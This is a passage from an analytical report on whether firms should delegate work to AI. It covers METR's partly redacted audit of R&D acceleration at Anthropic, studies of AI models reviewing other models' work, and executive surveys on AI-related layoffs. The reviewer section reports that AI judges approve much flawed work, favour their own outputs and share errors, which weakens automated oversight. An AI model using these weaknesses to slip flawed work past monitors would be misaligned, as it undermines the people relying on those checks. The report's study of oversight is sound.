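The party under audit often owns the logs, and may decide who sees them and what those people can publish. METR faced this problem when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took about 1,100 hours, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal records of benchmark scores, computing use, staff numbers and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

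Using internal data that outsiders could not see, METR included Anthropic's unreleased models in the trend and learned when each had become available to employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with no lasting change in pace, but that the unreleased models make this reading untenable. METR could also compare staff impressions with measured progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that employees in informal polls estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Faster individual work need not speed up model development by the same factor, but the gap between the estimates and measured progress shows that the polls would have been a poor guide to the pace of development.

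The auditors also found that Anthropic's public account was less informative than its private one. In August, the company told the public that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. According to Brinsa, METR read the private version of the same report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

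Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because, as the report discloses, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The main public evidence is a combined benchmark score, which rose about 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. From these figures alone, readers can't rule out a small acceleration or tell how much the redacted evidence should narrow the range. Outsiders also can't verify METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The redactions also covered details of bottlenecks, which bear on whether the acceleration will continue.

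Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that outside evaluators should see information that is too sensitive to publish and share their reasoned conclusions. Readers then depend on the evaluator's judgement and independence instead of the company's. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR's conclusion went further than Anthropic's August statement, which is some evidence that the arrangement did not make METR lenient.

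Control over access matters as much as control over publication. Partway through METR's review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities, so METR reached no conclusion on that question.

A third party could check the redacted evidence without publishing it. In November, a UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with the conclusions, but the company holds the evidence, so its agreement is not an independent check. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

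METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust. An insurer that rents an AI system can ask for similar terms before it signs the contract. It should keep its own copy of the logs, including the full tool results, and choose the auditor itself. If the vendor withholds anything, the auditor should be free to tell the insurer what kind of evidence is missing and which findings it affects.

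## Review by a second model

Experts can audit only a sample of the logs, but a second AI model can review every case for well under a dollar each. At the insurer, the second model would approve or reject each settlement before it goes out, and staff would redo the rejected ones.

The simplest form of review is to have the same model check the work in a new session, without access to the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that this works better than asking the model to check its work repeatedly in the original session. A firm can also use a model from a different developer, ask the reviewer to find faults rather than judge whether the work is right, or collect votes from a panel of models.

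### What an approval is worth

Suppose 60% of the system's settlements are right, and the reviewer approves 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it approves 540 right settlements and 280 wrong ones, so only 66% of the approved settlements are right. If *p* is the system's success rate, *g* the share of good work that the reviewer approves and *b* the share of bad work that it approves, the share of approved work that is good is

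*pg* / (*pg* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

A stricter reviewer that approved only 20% of the wrong settlements would raise this share to 87%, still just under the insurer's 88% threshold.

Without review, the system costs the insurer $162 a claim once errors are included. If staff redo the rejected claims, the lenient reviewer reduces this to about $123 and the strict one to about $53, not counting the cost of the reviews. Staff working alone cost $50 a claim. A system with a 60% success rate can therefore fail to be worth using even when a reviewer catches four-fifths of its errors.

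A reviewer's overall accuracy can hide how lenient it is. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that most of the models it tested as reviewers approved nearly everything. If 92% of settlements are right, a reviewer that approves them all is 92% accurate but catches no errors.

### Models judging their own kind

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how well a model can judge work by another copy of itself. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and separate copies of the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, the reviewers saw only the task and the existing code. During it, they read the attempt so far at three checkpoints, and afterwards they saw the finished change. In a further test, reviewers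 were told to search the finished change for bugs before giving an estimate. The reviewers could read files but not run the code.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
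| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Broken tasks alone can't explain the overconfidence. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, so some recorded failures may have been successes. But even if every broken task were a success wrongly recorded as a failure, GPT-5.2-Codex would have succeeded about 65% of the time, less than the 73% its reviewers estimated after the work. The same is true of the other two models.

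The reviewers could barely tell good work from bad, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.64. Seeing the finished change seemed to make them less accurate, although with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code reassures the reviewer. In one task, the reviewer initially gave a 45% chance of success because the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a plausible change, a reviewer gave 82%, but the change failed.

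Estimates made during the work were also of little use. Between the first checkpoint and the last, the average estimate fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5. Confidence fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed, so a manager could not have used it to stop the failing ones early.

Telling reviewers to look for bugs improved their calibration. The share of failed attempts given a 70% or higher chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. For a one-line change that failed, an ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance of success, while the reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would drop the new information and estimated 25%. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad work, and a simple correction based on past results would have calibrated them better. The other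 two models lowered their estimates more for bad work, though the difference was not statistically significant. Looking for bugs cost $0.52 a case, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

The three models were usually wrong even when they agreed. Before the work, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Gemini's estimates of the chance of success averaged 99%, so nearly all of the shared predictions must have been of success. When the models looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

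### Newer reviewers that can run tests

Better models with better tools have not solved the problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models from 2026 review code and let them write and run their own tests. Each model reviewed 1,090 correct answers and 1,090 wrong ones, matched so that the same author had produced a right and a wrong answer to the same request. Hidden tests from the original software projects determined which answers were correct.

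Claude Opus 5.5 was the best reviewer. It approved 92% of the correct work and 77% of the wrong work. In the example above, 64% of the settlements it approved would be right, compared with 60% of all settlements. GPT-6 Astra approved only 40% of the wrong work, but also only 42% of the correct work. Of the settlements it approved, 61% would be right, and staff would have to redo more than half of the claims. The wrong code had been submitted as finished, so its errors were probably harder to recognise than average, but a reviewer at the insurer would face the same kind of error.

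Some models also judged their own work more leniently, even though nothing identified the author. The three GPT models approved 68–82% of their own wrong code but only 37–52% of other models'. Gemini did not favor its own work in a small test by Kaddour and colleagues, where both it and GPT rated GPT's work higher.

### Automated judges compared with people

The Remote Labor Index showed that when a firm upgrades an AI system but keeps the same reviewer, the reviewer can overstate the new system's success rate. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens the AI system's work and a freelancer's in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The center set the judge's threshold so that it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier AI systems, as human judges had. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, 2.9 times the 6.25% that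 human judges accepted, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, 2.3 times the human judges' 8.33%.

Of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, the judge accepted about 43 and people accepted 15, so at least 28 of the judge's acceptances were wrong. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. A manager could use such a judge to choose between two systems, but not to learn whether either one meets a threshold.

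According to the Center for AI Safety, the judge fails because checking a project requires operating professional software, the skill that current agents are worst at. Such a judge can easily miss the malformed 3D model behind GPT-5.5's picture of a bathroom.

GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. This gap is more serious than it looks, because Patwardhan and colleagues gave half credit when one judge called a tie and the other picked a winner. A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50%. The automated grader beat that by at most 16 points and the experts by at most 21. The grader was based on GPT-5 and agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because it favoured work like its own. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons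 such as having no internet access.

AI judges can be too harsh as well as too lenient. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models marked student projects out of 100. GPT-6 Sol's marks averaged 48 points below those of human teaching assistants, and Claude Opus 5.5's averaged 41 below. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, averaged only six points below the assistants, but of the seven models its ranking of the projects agreed least with theirs, while Opus 5.5's agreed most. A reviewer with a realistic average can therefore be poor at picking out the bad cases.

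Judges do much better when they check specific facts. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, compared an automated rater with three experts on objective criteria, such as whether a calculated value was correct or a required field was present. The rater disagreed with the majority of the experts on 3.8% of the criteria. If errors at that rate were independent, a piece of work with 20 criteria would still get at least one wrong mark more than half the time. The insurer would probably learn more by asking whether the payment is within the policy limit and whether the file contains every document the letter cites than by asking whether the settlement is good.

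### Why reviewers share mistakes

A second reviewer helps only if it misses different errors from the first. Suppose 60% of proposed settlements are right, each of two reviewers approves 90% of good work and 20% of bad work, and the insurer releases a settlement only if both approve. If the reviewers' errors are independent, 97% of the released settlements will be right. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the figure will be 87%, the same as with one reviewer.

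AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they had chosen the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models may therefore become less useful as checks on one another as they improve. When the researchers graded the other models against one model's answers, the results overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake.

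Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. If *k* judges have an average correlation *φ* between their errors, their votes contain as much information as

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one implies the other. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time, so full agreement did mean something, but nine independent judges would almost never have been wrong together. With the same correlation, the insurer's two strict reviewers would bring the share of right settlements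 to about 93%.

Other panels had similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the style of the instructions did not remove their shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones, but the panel still beat each of its members. A panel can do worse than its best member, though. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

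Different models catch some different errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and pieces of code. Two reviews by fresh copies of the author model caught 42.7% of them. Replacing one of these with a review by a strong model from another developer raised the share to 56.7%. Two reviews by the strong outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so its ability may have mattered more than its difference from the author model. A weaker outside model did no better than a copy of the author model. AICET recommends a minority veto, in which the firm treats work as suspect if even a few reviewers flag it, and found this much more robust than a majority vote. The veto will also send more good work to staff.

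### Critics that improve the work

A reviewer's criticism can improve the work even if its approval proves little. In a worker-critic loop, one agent does the task, another criticises the result and the first revises it. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety told the critic to act like a demanding client, opening the files and checking them against the brief. The worker revised until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. The Center says this improved the results but doesn't say by how much.

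Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, measured the gain from review for seven coding models, each paired with the same separate critic. The critic could inspect the work and run its own checks but not change anything. Depending on the critic's instructions and what it could see, review raised average accuracy on command-line tasks by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points and raised cost by 13% to 25%. On SWE-bench Verified, accuracy rose by 3.9 to 6.6 points and cost by at most 4%. Rejecting the agent's first submission and telling it to keep working raised accuracy by two to six points but raised cost by about 50% to 75%. In blind comparisons of visual products, human raters also preferred the reviewed ones.

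A reviewer that is weaker than the model it reviews can make the work worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each solved 116 programming problems and then corrected each other's answers without running the code. Opus raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 71.6% to 89.7%. GPT-5.5 lowered Opus's from 91.4% to 82.8%, because it fixed three answers and broke 13. Opus alone also did slightly better than GPT-5.5 with Opus as its reviewer, and cost $0.23 a problem instead of $0.44. A firm considering a stronger model as a reviewer should therefore first test whether that model could do the work itself.

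Criticism is less useful when it contains many false alarms. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found that a model reviewing its own answers rejected 35% of the correct ones. Self-review took 6.6 rejections for each useful correction, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family. The damage was limited mainly because the answering model kept its answer after 15 of the 18 false rejections. The three answers it changed all became wrong.

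Specific criticism also works better than vague criticism. When Cuadron and Gupta told models that their code had failed the hidden tests, without saying why, the models repaired a third to a half of their failures in one round. For two of the models, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as three rounds of saying that something was wrong.

### Choosing what people should check

A rejection can be much more informative than an approval. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied how ten agents checked their own work on command-line tasks. About 93% of the errors the checks found were real. But the checks missed nearly four in ten wrong results, and only about half of the results that passed were right. The insurer could therefore use a reviewer to decide which claims staff should look at, without treating the rest as proven.

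The benefit depends on how many right settlements the reviewer rejects. Suppose the system settles 92% of 1,000 claims a month correctly, and the reviewer is as accurate on claims as Claude Opus 5.5 was on code. It would reject 18 of the 80 wrong settlements and 72 of the 920 right ones. Redoing a wrong settlement saves $350, and redoing a right one costs $50, including the chance that staff introduce an error. The insurer would gain about $2,700 a month, or about $2,500 after paying $0.23 for each review. A reviewer with GPT-6 Astra's error rates would catch 48 wrong settlements but also reject 537 right ones, and the insurer would lose about $10,000 a month.

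A human reviewer can be better value than a cheaper AI reviewer. Under the earlier assumptions, a human who costs $10 a claim catches 64 of the 80 errors and saves about $12,000 a month, provided they raise no false alarms. The AI reviewer would come closer to that saving if it caught more errors. The research organisation RAND reports that its best automated grader did about as well as a small group of non-experts, using several orders of magnitude less time and money. A firm can also use both kinds of reviewer, as OpenAI did when AI agents investigated suspicious benchmark tasks before a researcher made the final judgement.

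A second model is also useful for ranking, which does not require a trustworthy absolute score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes using a panel of AI judges to rank models on GDPval's tasks. For another benchmark of office work, Artificial Analysis uses judges from three developers to reduce favouritism towards any one model family.

### When a review counts as independent evidence

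A review's independence depends largely on what the reviewer can look up. If an insurance claim form gives the wrong accident date, a copy of the model that handled the claim can catch the error by comparing the form with the garage's invoice, but another company's model that reads only the form will miss it. Test results and ledger entries are better evidence than a second opinion on the same file.

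The insurer also has to measure *g* and *b* on its own claims. It can do this with little extra work by running the reviewer on the system's answers to the held-out test claims, since the experts have already established the right outcomes. It can also have the reviewer settle the same claims from scratch and count how often the reviewer and the system make the same mistakes.

*b* is harder to measure for a more accurate system, because the reviewer sees fewer errors. In a 500-claim test, a system that is right 60% of the time produces 200 wrong settlements. If the reviewer approves 40 of them, the interval for *b* runs from about 15% to 26%. A system that is right 92% of the time produces only 40 wrong settlements, and if the reviewer approves eight, the interval runs from about 10% to 35%. The insurer can add wrong settlements on purpose, as Song did with planted errors, but these may be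 easier or harder to spot than the system's real mistakes.

The insurer should repeat the measurement whenever it changes the reviewer or the system under review, because the Remote Labor Index's judge failed on newer models even though the judge had not changed. Until the insurer has current figures, it should treat the reviewer's approval like the system's own claim of success and keep estimating the success rate from expert grades.

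## What surveys say about how organisations decided

Few firms publish their reasons for deciding whether to delegate work to AI, so the broadest evidence comes from surveys of executives and of the teams that run AI systems. Many executives say they acted on what they expected AI to do, before seeing it do so in their own firm.

### Cutting jobs in anticipation

In December 2025, Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries, and *Harvard Business Review* published the results the following month. Tom's Hardware's *Claimed 1,100% increase in AI-driven layoffs in 2025 might be misleading* reports that more than 600 of the executives (about 60%) had laid off staff because of what they expected AI to be able to do. Another 29% had slowed hiring for the same reason, and only 2% had made large cuts because of AI already in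 use. The 2% leaves out small cuts, so it isn't directly comparable with the 60%. But if each executive gave only one answer, at most 9% made smaller cuts because of AI in use, and anticipatory layoffs were still at least five times as common as cuts of any size because of AI in use.

The 60% that acted in anticipation may include firms that had evidence, such as one that ran a successful pilot and dismissed staff before the full rollout. A survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, is more relevant. According to HRTech Edge, 23% of companies that had made layoffs linked them to general assumptions about AI rather than specific analysis. The true share is probably higher, since few managers like to admit this.

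Cutting staff in anticipation of AI's effects can also be reasonable. AI improves quickly, staffing plans cover several years, and a hiring freeze lets a firm shrink slowly while it keeps experienced people who could take the work back. But the case for doing so depends on how accurate the forecasts are. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a report from McKinsey, a consultancy that advises firms on AI, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found that 32% of respondents in mid-2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, only 14% reported that it had. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern. The share expecting cuts in the coming year has nevertheless risen to 39%.

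Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives for *Firm Data on AI* and found that their year-ahead predictions of sales and employment growth were usually close to what happened. The executives had much less experience to draw on when making predictions about AI. They used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at work.

### What finance chiefs believed

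Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, which don't sell AI products, regularly survey American finance chiefs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) analysed 748 responses from November 2025 to January 2026. The executives said AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025, but their estimates of its effects on revenue and employment imply a gain of only 0.6%.

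The researchers suggest that revenue takes time to catch up with better work. The finance chiefs may also have overestimated the gain, as METR's developers and the British civil servants did with their own time savings. The chiefs' forecasts for 2026 fit the researchers' explanation, though forecasts can't show whether the gain is real. The revenue and employment effects they expect imply a gain of 1.8%, the same as they reported for 2025.

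The survey also asked the executives to describe the roles of employees who "were (or you expect to be) replaced by AI tools". In their written answers, 44% described some replacement, 50% said there was none and 6% were unsure. The 44% combines past and expected replacement, and a firm can move an employee whose role disappears to other work, so the figure doesn't show how many firms plan AI job cuts, although Angelo (2026) treats it that way in the *Fortune* article *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year*. The firms that described replacement expected AI to shrink their total employment by an average of only 0.55% in 2026.

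None of the survey's 19 questions on AI was about how firms had tested their systems. The closest evidence comes from firms that had not spent money on AI, which could choose more than one reason for this. Of these firms, 42% said the technology was too immature and 33% said they didn't know enough about what it could do, but only 7% said AI had failed to meet their expectations in use. Decisions against AI therefore also seem to rest more on general impressions than on trials.

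### How teams that run agents test them

People who build and operate AI agents are closer to the evidence than finance chiefs. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, then analysed the 86 responses about systems in pilot or full use. Only 39% of the teams surveyed had compared their agent with the existing software or people, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. Without a baseline, a team can't work out its threshold for delegation.

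Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. They relied on comparing versions in live use, user feedback and monitoring. The other five had built their own test sets, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. Some teams could not quickly find out whether the work was right. For example, an agent that prepares requests for insurance approval got feedback only when money was lost or a patient's approval came late.

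Of the 31 teams that answered the question about evaluation, 74% used human checks, the most common method, and 52% used an AI judge, usually together with human checks. Because so few teams answered, the interval for the 74% runs from about 57% to 86%. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. These teams may have good evidence that the agent and its human checkers work well together, but that evidence would no longer apply if the firm dismissed the checkers.

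The sample could overstate or understate how much organisations test. It came largely from the researchers' own professional networks, so typical firms may test less. It also leaves out teams that tested an agent thoroughly and then abandoned it. The funders include Amazon, Google and IBM, which sell AI services, and some of the researchers work for IBM or for the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. However, the finding that most teams do without formal tests does little to make those companies look good.

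### What followed

Most executives report that AI has so far changed little. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Answers about AI's effects ranged from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. More than 90% of executives saw no effect on their firm's employment over the previous three years, and 89% saw none on sales per employee. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. British firms that expected cuts said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which a count of layoffs would miss.

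This is probably the most reliable of the executive surveys. Central banks help run three of its four national panels, and public and charitable funders paid for the research. The American and British panels don't pay their members, and staff confirm members' identities by telephone. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which up to 80% of respondents to paid online surveys of specialised groups were impostors.

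Gartner (2026), which sells research and advice to executives, surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025. Their firms all had at least $1 billion in revenue and were piloting or using AI agents or other automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions, which were almost equally common whether the technology had brought high returns, modest returns or losses. If firms had cut jobs only where automation had worked well, cuts should have been more common among those with high returns.

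Gartner goes further and concludes that layoffs do not create returns. The survey can't establish that, because nobody knows what the same firms would have earned if they had kept their staff. The sample is also small. If it was split evenly between firms with high and low returns, a difference of up to about eight percentage points in how often they cut jobs could easily be due to chance. The press release also promotes Gartner's conferences and a client report that recommends investing in people.

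In McKinsey's more recent survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. Only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. As in the Duke survey, respondents reported larger gains in productivity than in financial results.

### Regret and rehiring

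Several surveys ask firms whether they regret their job cuts. Careerminds questioned 600 human resources managers who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months. HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reports that 32.7% of the organisations with AI-led layoffs had rehired for 25% to 50% of the roles they cut, and 35.6% for more than half. In 52.1% of cases, the rehiring came within six months. CPA Practice Advisor reported on regret in 2026 under the headline *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds*.

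The regret is weaker evidence about AI than it sounds. According to HRD, most respondents regretted how they had handled the layoffs, and a manager can regret dismissing someone clumsily or choosing the wrong person without thinking that AI did the work badly. Careerminds also stands to gain from the finding, because it sells software for mapping employees' skills before a restructuring. According to Innovative Human Capital, the survey ran from 12 to 14 February 2026. Finding 600 such managers in three days suggests an online panel, which may have the impostor problem that Yotzov and colleagues describe.

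Other surveys find less rehiring. Orgvue found that 32% of organisations that cut jobs expecting AI savings had rehired. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) describes a survey of 2,000 hiring managers by Robert Half, a recruitment company that earns money when firms hire. About 29% of the companies had rehired for the exact roles they had eliminated, and 38% of the managers said they had underestimated the need for human quality control. The last finding is the most useful for a delegation decision, because a firm can measure how much checking is needed before delegating, for example in shadow mode.

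The true rate of reversal is therefore uncertain, but even 30% would be high for decisions that involve severance pay, recruitment and lost experience. Some rehiring would have happened anyway, because firms rehire when they have cut too many jobs or when their business grows. HRreview's *AI regret* reports an earlier Orgvue survey of 1,000 senior leaders, in which 39% had made redundancies after introducing AI and 55% of those admitted mistakes in choosing the redundancies.

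### Ordinary layoffs credited to AI

The outplacement company Challenger, Gray & Christmas records announced job cuts and the reasons employers give. According to Tom's Hardware, employers cited AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million cuts in 2025. Angelo (2026), in *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*, reports a further 49,135 by May 2026. These figures assume that executives know why they cut jobs and say so honestly.

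Executives may prefer to attribute layoffs to greater efficiency rather than to overhiring or lost customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, a practice known as AI washing, but that AI was also displacing some workers. According to Tom's Hardware, two reports from January 2026 reached similar conclusions. The consultancy Oxford Economics attributed most of the cuts to ordinary business conditions, and the research firm Forrester found that companies announcing AI layoffs rarely had a mature system ready to do the work. Some technology companies have also cut staff to free up cash for data centres, so AI caused those layoffs without taking over the workers' tasks.

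If executives attribute layoffs to AI to please investors, the tactic doesn't work reliably. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, describes a study of AI-related layoff announcements by American public companies over five years, which found an average share-price reaction close to zero. Employees' online reviews became much more negative about AI after the announcements. This evidence doesn't depend on executives' survey answers, but it can't show whether a company had tested its AI system before cutting jobs.

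Misattribution also makes the counts hard to compare. Angelo claims a ninefold rise by dividing the 502,000 jobs that the Duke survey implies for 2026 by Challenger's 55,000 for 2025. The Duke figure is a net change in employment, which includes vacancies that firms leave unfilled, whereas Challenger counts announced layoffs. The researchers' interval for the 502,000 runs from 78,000 to 925,000, so even if the two measures were comparable, the rise could be from 1.4-fold to 17-fold.

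### Why the figures disagree

A poll by the consultancy KPMG seems to contradict the picture of widespread cuts. Between 26 January and 17 February 2026, KPMG surveyed 100 chief executives of American companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reports that 9% planned to reduce their workforce that year because of AI, while 55% expected to hire more. By contrast, Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* cites a survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 99% of chief executives expected at least some AI-related reduction in headcount within two years.

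Much of the disagreement comes from the questions.

| Survey | What the figure counts | Share | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercer | Chief executives who expect at least some reduction within two years | 99% | Sells workforce consulting |
| Davenport and Srinivasan | Executives who laid off staff in anticipation of AI | About 60% | Their institute's sponsor sells AI training |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Finance chiefs who described a role that AI had replaced or would replace | 44% | None obvious |
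| Tinkoff and colleagues | Respondents whose workforce shrank in the past year partly because of AI | 14% | McKinsey sells AI consulting |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives who saw any effect of AI on employment in three years | Under 10% | None obvious |
| KPMG | Chief executives who plan a smaller workforce this year because of AI | 9% | Sells AI consulting |

A company that replaces 50 clerks and hires 60 engineers would count towards both Mercer's 99% and KPMG's 55%. The period a survey covers also matters. In KPMG's global survey in the summer of 2025, 35% of chief executives planned AI-related reductions in some areas over the next two to five years. Company size probably explains part of the remaining difference, since AI-related reductions in the Duke survey were concentrated in larger firms and Yotzov and colleagues included many small ones.

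Differences in wording can't easily explain the gap between Davenport and Srinivasan's 60% and KPMG's 9%, because both figures concern actual or planned cuts. Executives who had already made cuts in 2025 might have planned no more for 2026, or those in the KPMG poll may have been reluctant to admit plans that would alarm their staff. The KPMG poll also covers only 100 people, giving a confidence interval of about 5% to 16%. The best-documented samples, those of Yotzov and colleagues and the Duke survey, suggest that AI had changed total employment very little by early 2026. This doesn't contradict the finding that firms made many of their cuts before the evidence justified them.

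The word "AI" also covers very different systems. Gartner's definition of autonomous business includes digital models of physical equipment and software that follows fixed rules, and Yotzov and colleagues count robots and driverless vehicles. Davenport and Srinivasan's full report found that 90% of organisations get value from AI. But according to HRTech Cube's *Study*, only 9% named generative AI, the kind behind chatbots and agents, as their most valuable type. Half named analytical AI and 40% named rule-based automation, both decades old. An executive's satisfaction with "AI" may therefore be unrelated to the system the firm is considering for a clerk's work.

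The same report found that 85% of organisations that formally report AI's value to their boards or investors get high value from it, against 15% of those that neither measure nor report it. It also found better results at firms that train staff and leaders. ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven't Realized Yet* names Scaled Agile, which sells such training, as the institute's sponsor. Measurement may help firms drop systems that don't work, but firms with good results also have more reason to report them. A survey could separate these two explanations by asking each firm what success rate it had measured for the AI before cutting any jobs, on how many cases, and how well its own staff had done on the same work.

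## Cases of automation adopted, tested and reversed

Individual cases can show what an organisation knew when it automated work and why it kept or reversed the change. Most accounts come from the organisations themselves, some of which sell AI.

### Klarna's customer service

In early 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, began using an AI assistant built on OpenAI's technology for most of its customer service chats. It also stopped hiring for more than a year, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025).

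Klarna's public evidence for its AI assistant came from one month of live use. Klarna (2024) announced in February that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It reported that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, came back with the same problem 25% less often, and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. It expected the assistant to increase profit by $40 million that year.

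The figure of 700 agents seems inconsistent with the other figures. At 160 hours a month, 700 people work 112,000 hours, or about three minutes for each of the 2.3 million chats, but customers had been spending 11 minutes. Both numbers can be right if human agents handle several chats at once, as Taobao's do, or if the assistant took the quickest questions. If it took the quickest questions, the comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because people would probably have been faster and better rated on those chats too. An outside test suggests that it did. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the technology writer Gergely Orosz found the assistant recited documentation and soon passed him to a person, so it worked mainly as a filter.

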